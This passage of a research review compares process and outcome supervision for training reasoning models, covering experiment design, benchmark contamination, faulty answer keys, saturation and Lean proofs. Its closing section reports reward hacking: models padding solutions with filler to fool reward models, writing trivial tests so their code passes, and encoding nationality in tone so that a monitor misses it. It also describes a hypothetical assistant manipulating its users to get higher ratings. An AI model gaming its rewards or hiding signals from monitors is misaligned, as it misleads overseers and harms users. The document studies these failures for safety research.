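OpenAI's small-scale experiment is the best controlled of the four, but it covers only ranking, and its labels come from a model.

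### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Two studies outside mathematics use parts of a cleaner design. One, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), compares outcome rewards with step rewards while keeping the architecture, initial weights, training budget, random seeds and test tasks the same. The two models behaved similarly. But the step rewards were designed to leave the best strategy unchanged, so the study tests the effect of changing the intermediate rewards, not of telling a model which steps are right.

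*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varies the weight of a process reward from 0 to 1 on logic tasks, with a roughly fixed training budget. Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward alone left the model worse at one family of tasks, abductive reasoning, than it was after pretraining. A process weight of 0.2 was enough to restore its performance. But in Palandye and colleagues' experiment, a weight of 0.1 gave a worse result than the outcome reward alone, so small weights need testing with several runs.

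An experiment could begin with 2,000 competition math problems and ten random solutions to each from one generator. Experts who know the final answer but have no reference solution would mark the first mistake in every solution. At five minutes each, marking the 20,000 solutions would take about 1,700 hours. The researchers would then train three reward models on the same solutions.

| Reward model | Source of the label | Face-mask solution (right answer, false second step) |
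|---|---|---|
| A | Program that checks the final answer | Correct |
| B | Experts' verdict on the whole solution | Incorrect |
| C | Experts' location of the first mistake | First step correct, second step incorrect |

The difference between A and B measures the harm done by false positives. The difference between B and C measures the value of knowing where the mistake is, because the same experts made both sets of labels in the same reading.

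The three models should start from the same weights and make the same number of passes through the data. B's verdict should appear at every step that C has a label for, so that the format is also the same. The researchers should choose each model's scoring rule on separate validation problems. They should also train every model on a sixteenth, a quarter and all of the solutions, and record how long the labelling took. Readers could then choose whether to compare the models at equal numbers of solutions, equal numbers of labels or equal labelling time.

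Each model needs about five training runs, with the same seeds across the three kinds of label. The test set should be large enough to detect a difference of three percentage points. At an accuracy of about 75%, detecting that difference four times out of five would take roughly 3,300 problems with an unpaired test, but only about 900 with a paired test if the two reward models disagreed on a tenth of the problems. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* uses a suitable method to calculate the uncertainty in its comparisons of training data. It resamples the test problems 10,000 times, keeping the two systems' results on each problem together.

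The researchers should not measure ranking by final answers alone. They could use the 3,400 solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected for ProcessBench to test whether each reward model can locate mistakes, and experts could read the solutions each model selects.

In the second stage, each reward model trains its own copies of the generator. The copies should have the same starting weights, learning rate and number of updates, and all three reward models should be retrained on the same schedule or not at all. The researchers must also choose in advance a way of combining C's step scores that generators can't exploit by padding their solutions, such as Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule. Experts who don't know which reward model trained which copy then grade the working on every test problem, even where the final answer is wrong, so that all the generators are judged on the same problems.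 If C ranked solutions better than B but the generators it trained reasoned no better than B's, step labels would be useful for choosing solutions but would not be a better training signal.

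## Whether mathematics benchmarks can test the claims

Supporters of process supervision claim that it produces more correct answers and sounder reasoning, and that it removes a model's incentive to game the measure of its success. An answer key is enough to test the claim about correct answers, but someone also has to read the working to test the claim about reasoning. Testing the claim about gaming requires a task in which the model's actions can affect its own feedback, and GSM8K and MATH contain no such tasks.

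### The case for mathematics

A program can grade the answers to most mathematics problems, and the solutions divide fairly naturally into steps. Recchia and colleagues add that mathematical errors are "relatively unambiguous". These features keep experiments affordable. Uesato and colleagues used only one dataset because annotators with the expertise to judge reasoning are expensive to recruit, and clinicians or lawyers would cost more than people who can check grade-school arithmetic.

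Errors are clearer in mathematics than in other fields, but the experts who labelled ProcessBench still could not agree on about 30% of its candidate solutions. This clarity also makes results from mathematics harder to generalise. Recchia and colleagues call it an open question whether process supervision in mathematics will help models find errors in medicine, law, language or biology.

### Two biases in opposite directions

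Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome; for example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. Training on outcomes should therefore encourage sound reasoning more in mathematics than in those domains. If this is right, mathematics experiments understate the advantage of process supervision in those domains.

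Lightman and colleagues suggest that MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives. If it does, experiments on MATH are biased in the other direction and overstate the advantage of process supervision over final-answer checks.

The two remarks are compatible because they compare mathematics with different tasks. In this invented example, a model makes 1,000 attempts at each of three tasks. Half of the attempts are sound, and 90% of the sound ones succeed.

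| Task | Unsound attempts that succeed | Unsound share of all successes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof read by a careful grader | 0% | 0% |
| Competition problem with a short answer | 10% | 10% |
| Advice rated by a user, where manipulation helps | 95% | 51% |

Outcome supervision rewards every successful attempt, sound or unsound. It works better for the proof than for the competition problem, which is the contrast Lightman and colleagues have in mind. It works much worse for the rated advice, where unsound attempts succeed slightly more often than sound ones, which is the case that worries Uesato and colleagues. A result on MATH may therefore be too favourable to process supervision for training a proof writer and not favourable enough for training an assistant.

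### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or answers were in a model's training data. Lightman and colleagues tried to remove MATH problems from their mathematical training text by matching strings, but string matching misses problems reworded online. They argue that any remaining contamination should affect all their methods similarly, so the comparison between them should mostly hold.

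That is reasonable for their ranking experiment, in which the PRM and the ORM chose from the same solutions, but it doesn't strictly follow. Problems that every method solves from memory reduce the measured difference between methods. If they make up a fifth of the test, a gap of 6 points on the other problems becomes 4.8 points overall. The reward models may also have memorized answers, since both started from GPT-4. This would probably help the ORM more, because it only has to predict whether the final answer is right. Contamination could therefore have made OpenAI's gap too small. The results on recent exams don't settle this, because the PRM's lead was small on the AMC questions, which are the most like MATH.

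The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, because training can change how readily a generator recalls what it has memorised. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, the 500 test problems from OpenAI's study. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and correctly answered 2% of them.

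They then trained both model families with GRPO on deliberately bad rewards. Randomly giving each solution a 1 or a 0 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, and so did rewarding solutions that matched a wrong answer. Neither helped the Llama model much. The test's dialogue format had lowered the Qwen model's starting score, and part of its gain came from adapting to that format.

To find out whether memory explained the rest, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. Few of the answers are round numbers, and one is 8586.00036544592. An all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive, so they gave partial credit for being close. With model answer *a*, correct answer *b* and a tiny constant *ε*, the reward is

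$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\varepsilon},1\right)$$

On five-step and ten-step problems, training with this reward steadily improved the Qwen model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

Their explanation depends on GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, here 20% of its old value in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which it cannot do, so only the lower limit applies. Under random rewards, this asymmetry tends to make likely tokens even more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it isn't favoured in this way. When a model has memorised a problem, the likely tokens lead to the right answer.

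Wu and colleagues compared correct rewards with incorrect ones, not process rewards with outcome rewards, but their results still show that a gain on a contaminated benchmark is poor evidence that a reward taught the model anything. Two rewards could appear equally good because both bring out the same memorised answers, or one could appear better because it brings out more of them. This affects the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose five-point lead for combined rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came mostly from the 40 problems of AMC 2023. When Wu and colleagues gave the same model the first 60% of each of 83 AMC problems, it completed 42% of them word for word, so the lead needs confirming on problems the model has not seen.

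An earlier paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), tested finished models on 1,205 new problems that people had written in the style of GSM8K. Readers could barely tell the new problems from the originals. When asked to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, and the drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K. The strongest models showed little or no drop.

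Altering existing problems takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret. In *GSM-Plus* (2024), GPT-4 solved 93.25% of a set of GSM8K problems and 85.58% of the altered versions, which people had corrected. One type of alteration adds a distracting sentence, which makes a problem harder even for a solver who has never seen the original.

Wu and colleagues generate their arithmetic problems, which avoids contamination entirely, and a model can hardly reach an answer with eleven decimal places by luck. The problems are therefore a clean test of whether a reward produces more right answers. But they are a poor test of whether process supervision reduces false positives, because lucky answers are so rare that there are almost no false positives to reduce.

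### Errors in the answer keys

Audits of GSM8K have found different error rates, partly because they count different faults. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 test problems on which OpenAI's o3 model could disagree with the key, and found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found wrong answers for about 2% of a harder subset, but that was only two problems.

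Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, were stricter. They had several models answer 300 GSM8K problems and inspected every problem that at least one model got wrong. Their introduction gives an error rate of 5%, but their table lists 27 faulty problems, which is 9%. In most of these, the fault is in the wording of the problem rather than in the answer key. In one, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, but a farmer then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". The method misses a faulty problem if every model gives the same answer as the key, so the true rate could be higher.

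If 2% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems are faulty, about 26 problems are affected, while DeepMind's PRM and ORM differed by nine problems. The faults don't necessarily favour either reward model, but they make such a small difference even less informative.

Faulty problems in the training data harm outcome supervision more than process supervision. When the answer key is wrong, a program that checks only final answers labels every sound solution incorrect and labels a flawed one correct if it happens to reach the keyed answer. A person who reads the steps can notice that the problem is faulty. DeepMind's annotators flagged ambiguous problems, and the researchers removed the step labels for them. The researchers describe no similar cleaning of the ORM's much larger training set. Some of the benefit of step labels may therefore come from having people read the problems.

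Harder benchmarks do not necessarily contain fewer errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a correction, published by Epoch in June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### Saturation

Vendrow and colleagues report that by January 2025 the best models solved about 95% of GSM8K and more than 90% of MATH. Neither benchmark separates strong models any longer. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

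On a saturated benchmark, process supervision can add few right answers. Suppose a generator trained on outcomes gets 15 of 500 problems wrong, and one trained on step labels gets 7 wrong. The second makes fewer than half as many errors, but the difference is 1.6 percentage points with a standard error of 0.9, so an unpaired test would not detect it reliably. Faulty problems could also account for many of the remaining errors. On a test with 43 problems, each problem is worth 2.3 points.

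Researchers can avoid the ceiling by using weaker models. Palandye and colleagues' 500-million-parameter generator solved only a third of GSM8K problems before training. But results from such models may not apply to the strong ones that developers most want to supervise.

The claim about reasoning is easier to test on a saturated benchmark. When two generators both solve nearly every problem, annotators can measure trace error on almost the same questions for each and compare their working directly. Flaws in the reasoning still have to be common enough to count, as they were in the solutions Mang and colleagues audited in 2025 for 32 hard-to-reason problems.

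### Written proofs and formal proofs

The outcome label for a written proof is a verdict on the whole argument, so proofs would test step labels against OpenAI's preferred baseline. Proofs would also test the claims about right answers and sound reasoning together, because a proof succeeds only if its reasoning is sound. Olympiad-level tests such as Hard2Verify (2025) and *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) show that researchers can grade such work. But expert reading is slow, and model graders may miss gaps in an argument.

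A computer can grade formal proofs without a human. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Lean checks whether the whole proof passes and, if it fails, reports which tactics contain errors. It can therefore supply both outcome and step labels for the same attempts, at almost no cost and without disagreement between labellers.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these labels to train two 7-billion-parameter provers. Every tactic in an accepted proof gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the first error and everything after it get −0.1. They subtract the group's pass rate from each tactic's reward and add the result to GRPO's outcome advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. If one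 proof in a group of four passes, the advantages at that token are as follows.

| Tactic | From the outcome | From the tactic reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Valid, before the first error of a failed proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| At or after the first error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Training discourages a valid tactic in a failed proof almost as strongly as it discourages the error. Most of the tactic reward therefore duplicates the outcome reward, and only the 0.05 difference between the valid tactic and the error depends on where the proof went wrong.

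Kim and Yun tested the provers on MiniF2F, which consists largely of competition problems, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempted proofs passed. The 57.9% figure is calculated from the gain they report.

| Reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
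|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactic only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The combined reward matched the outcome reward or beat it by at most 1.3 points. Tactic rewards alone showed no consistent advantage. Kim and Yun conclude that tactic-level supervision beats outcome-only training in most settings, but another of their tests suggests that knowing where the error lies contributed little. When they gave valid and invalid tactics in failed proofs the same penalty, STP-Lean's score on MiniF2F fell only from 59.2% to 58.7% with 64 attempts, and it rose from 57.1% to 57.7% with 32. On ProofNet it fell by about a point with either number of attempts. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic.

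*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) also found little benefit from finer rewards. The model scored 68.4% with a plain reward for success or failure, slightly more with a reward based on the number of tactics, and slightly less with rewards for using powerful automated tactics or for reducing the number of unproved goals. The finer rewards measure style and progress, so the experiment doesn't test labels for correctness.

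Lean is a good way to test whether step labels lead to more successful proofs. It can't show whether step labels make the reasoning in successful proofs sounder, because Lean accepts only valid proofs. A valid tactic also may not help finish the proof, just as a correct sum in the Game of 24 may not help reach 24. Kim and Yun had their provers write Lean without any explanation in ordinary language, so their results are weak evidence about training on the written reasoning that people read.

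### Gaming the measure of success

The safety argument for process supervision concerns tampering, in which a model corrupts the source of its feedback to get a better score. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction, which might steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rated each action on its merits, later changes in their preferences would not raise the reward for earlier actions, so training would not encourage the steering. The researchers list this among the benefits "yet to be empirically validated".

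GSM8K can't validate the claim about tampering, because the model can only write lines of a solution, and no line can change the answer key. Mathematics experiments have tested a related risk, that a generator will exploit the mistakes of a reward model. The evidence on this risk goes against process supervision as researchers have practised it. Generators learned to earn high scores from process reward models by writing filler steps and birthday greetings, while a plain answer check was harder to exploit.

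In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the tampering argument outside mathematics. In one task, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for each step. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made passing code easy to write. Its total reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

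Step rewards did not prevent this because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each action with the rewards that follow it. The remedy, which the researchers call MONA, trains each action only on its own reward. With step rewards *rⱼ* and a discount *γ* on later rewards, action *i* is trained to maximise

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i$$

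Suppose that trivial tests earn a reward of 0.90 and lead to code that earns 1.00, while thorough tests earn 0.95 and lead to code that earns 0.60. Ordinary training without a discount adds the two rewards, so it favors the trivial tests, by 1.90 to 1.55. MONA counts only the reward for the tests when it reinforces them, so it favors the thorough ones, by 0.95 to 0.90. In the experiment, MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training and produced better programs.

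In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch it.

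The source of the step rewards also mattered. When Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each summary by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring that model's decision, the hidden signal reappeared even under MONA. Monte Carlo labels also score a step by what happens when a model continues from it, so a PRM trained on them would probably lose the protection against tampering, even if it ranked solutions well.

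GRPO with step rewards, as Shao and colleagues defined it, credits each step with the rewards from later steps, so it keeps the incentive that MONA removes. By contrast, the PRM version of reinforcement learning in DeepMind's 2022 experiment treated every step as a separate episode, which is close to MONA. This could not improve safety on GSM8K, because the generator had nothing to tamper with.

MONA does not stop a model from exploiting a mistake in the reward for a single step, as happened with the filler steps. It may also reduce performance, because a model can't learn a good strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend it for tasks where outcomes are hard to measure, unlike mathematics benchmarks with reliable answer keys.

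Researchers could still build a mathematical version of the programming experiment. A model would translate a problem into a formal statement in Lean and then prove that statement. It could game the measure by writing a statement easier than the original problem, much as the programming model wrote trivial tests. One copy of the model would train on the summed rewards for both steps, and another would train on each step's own reward. Experts would then check how often each copy had changed the problem.
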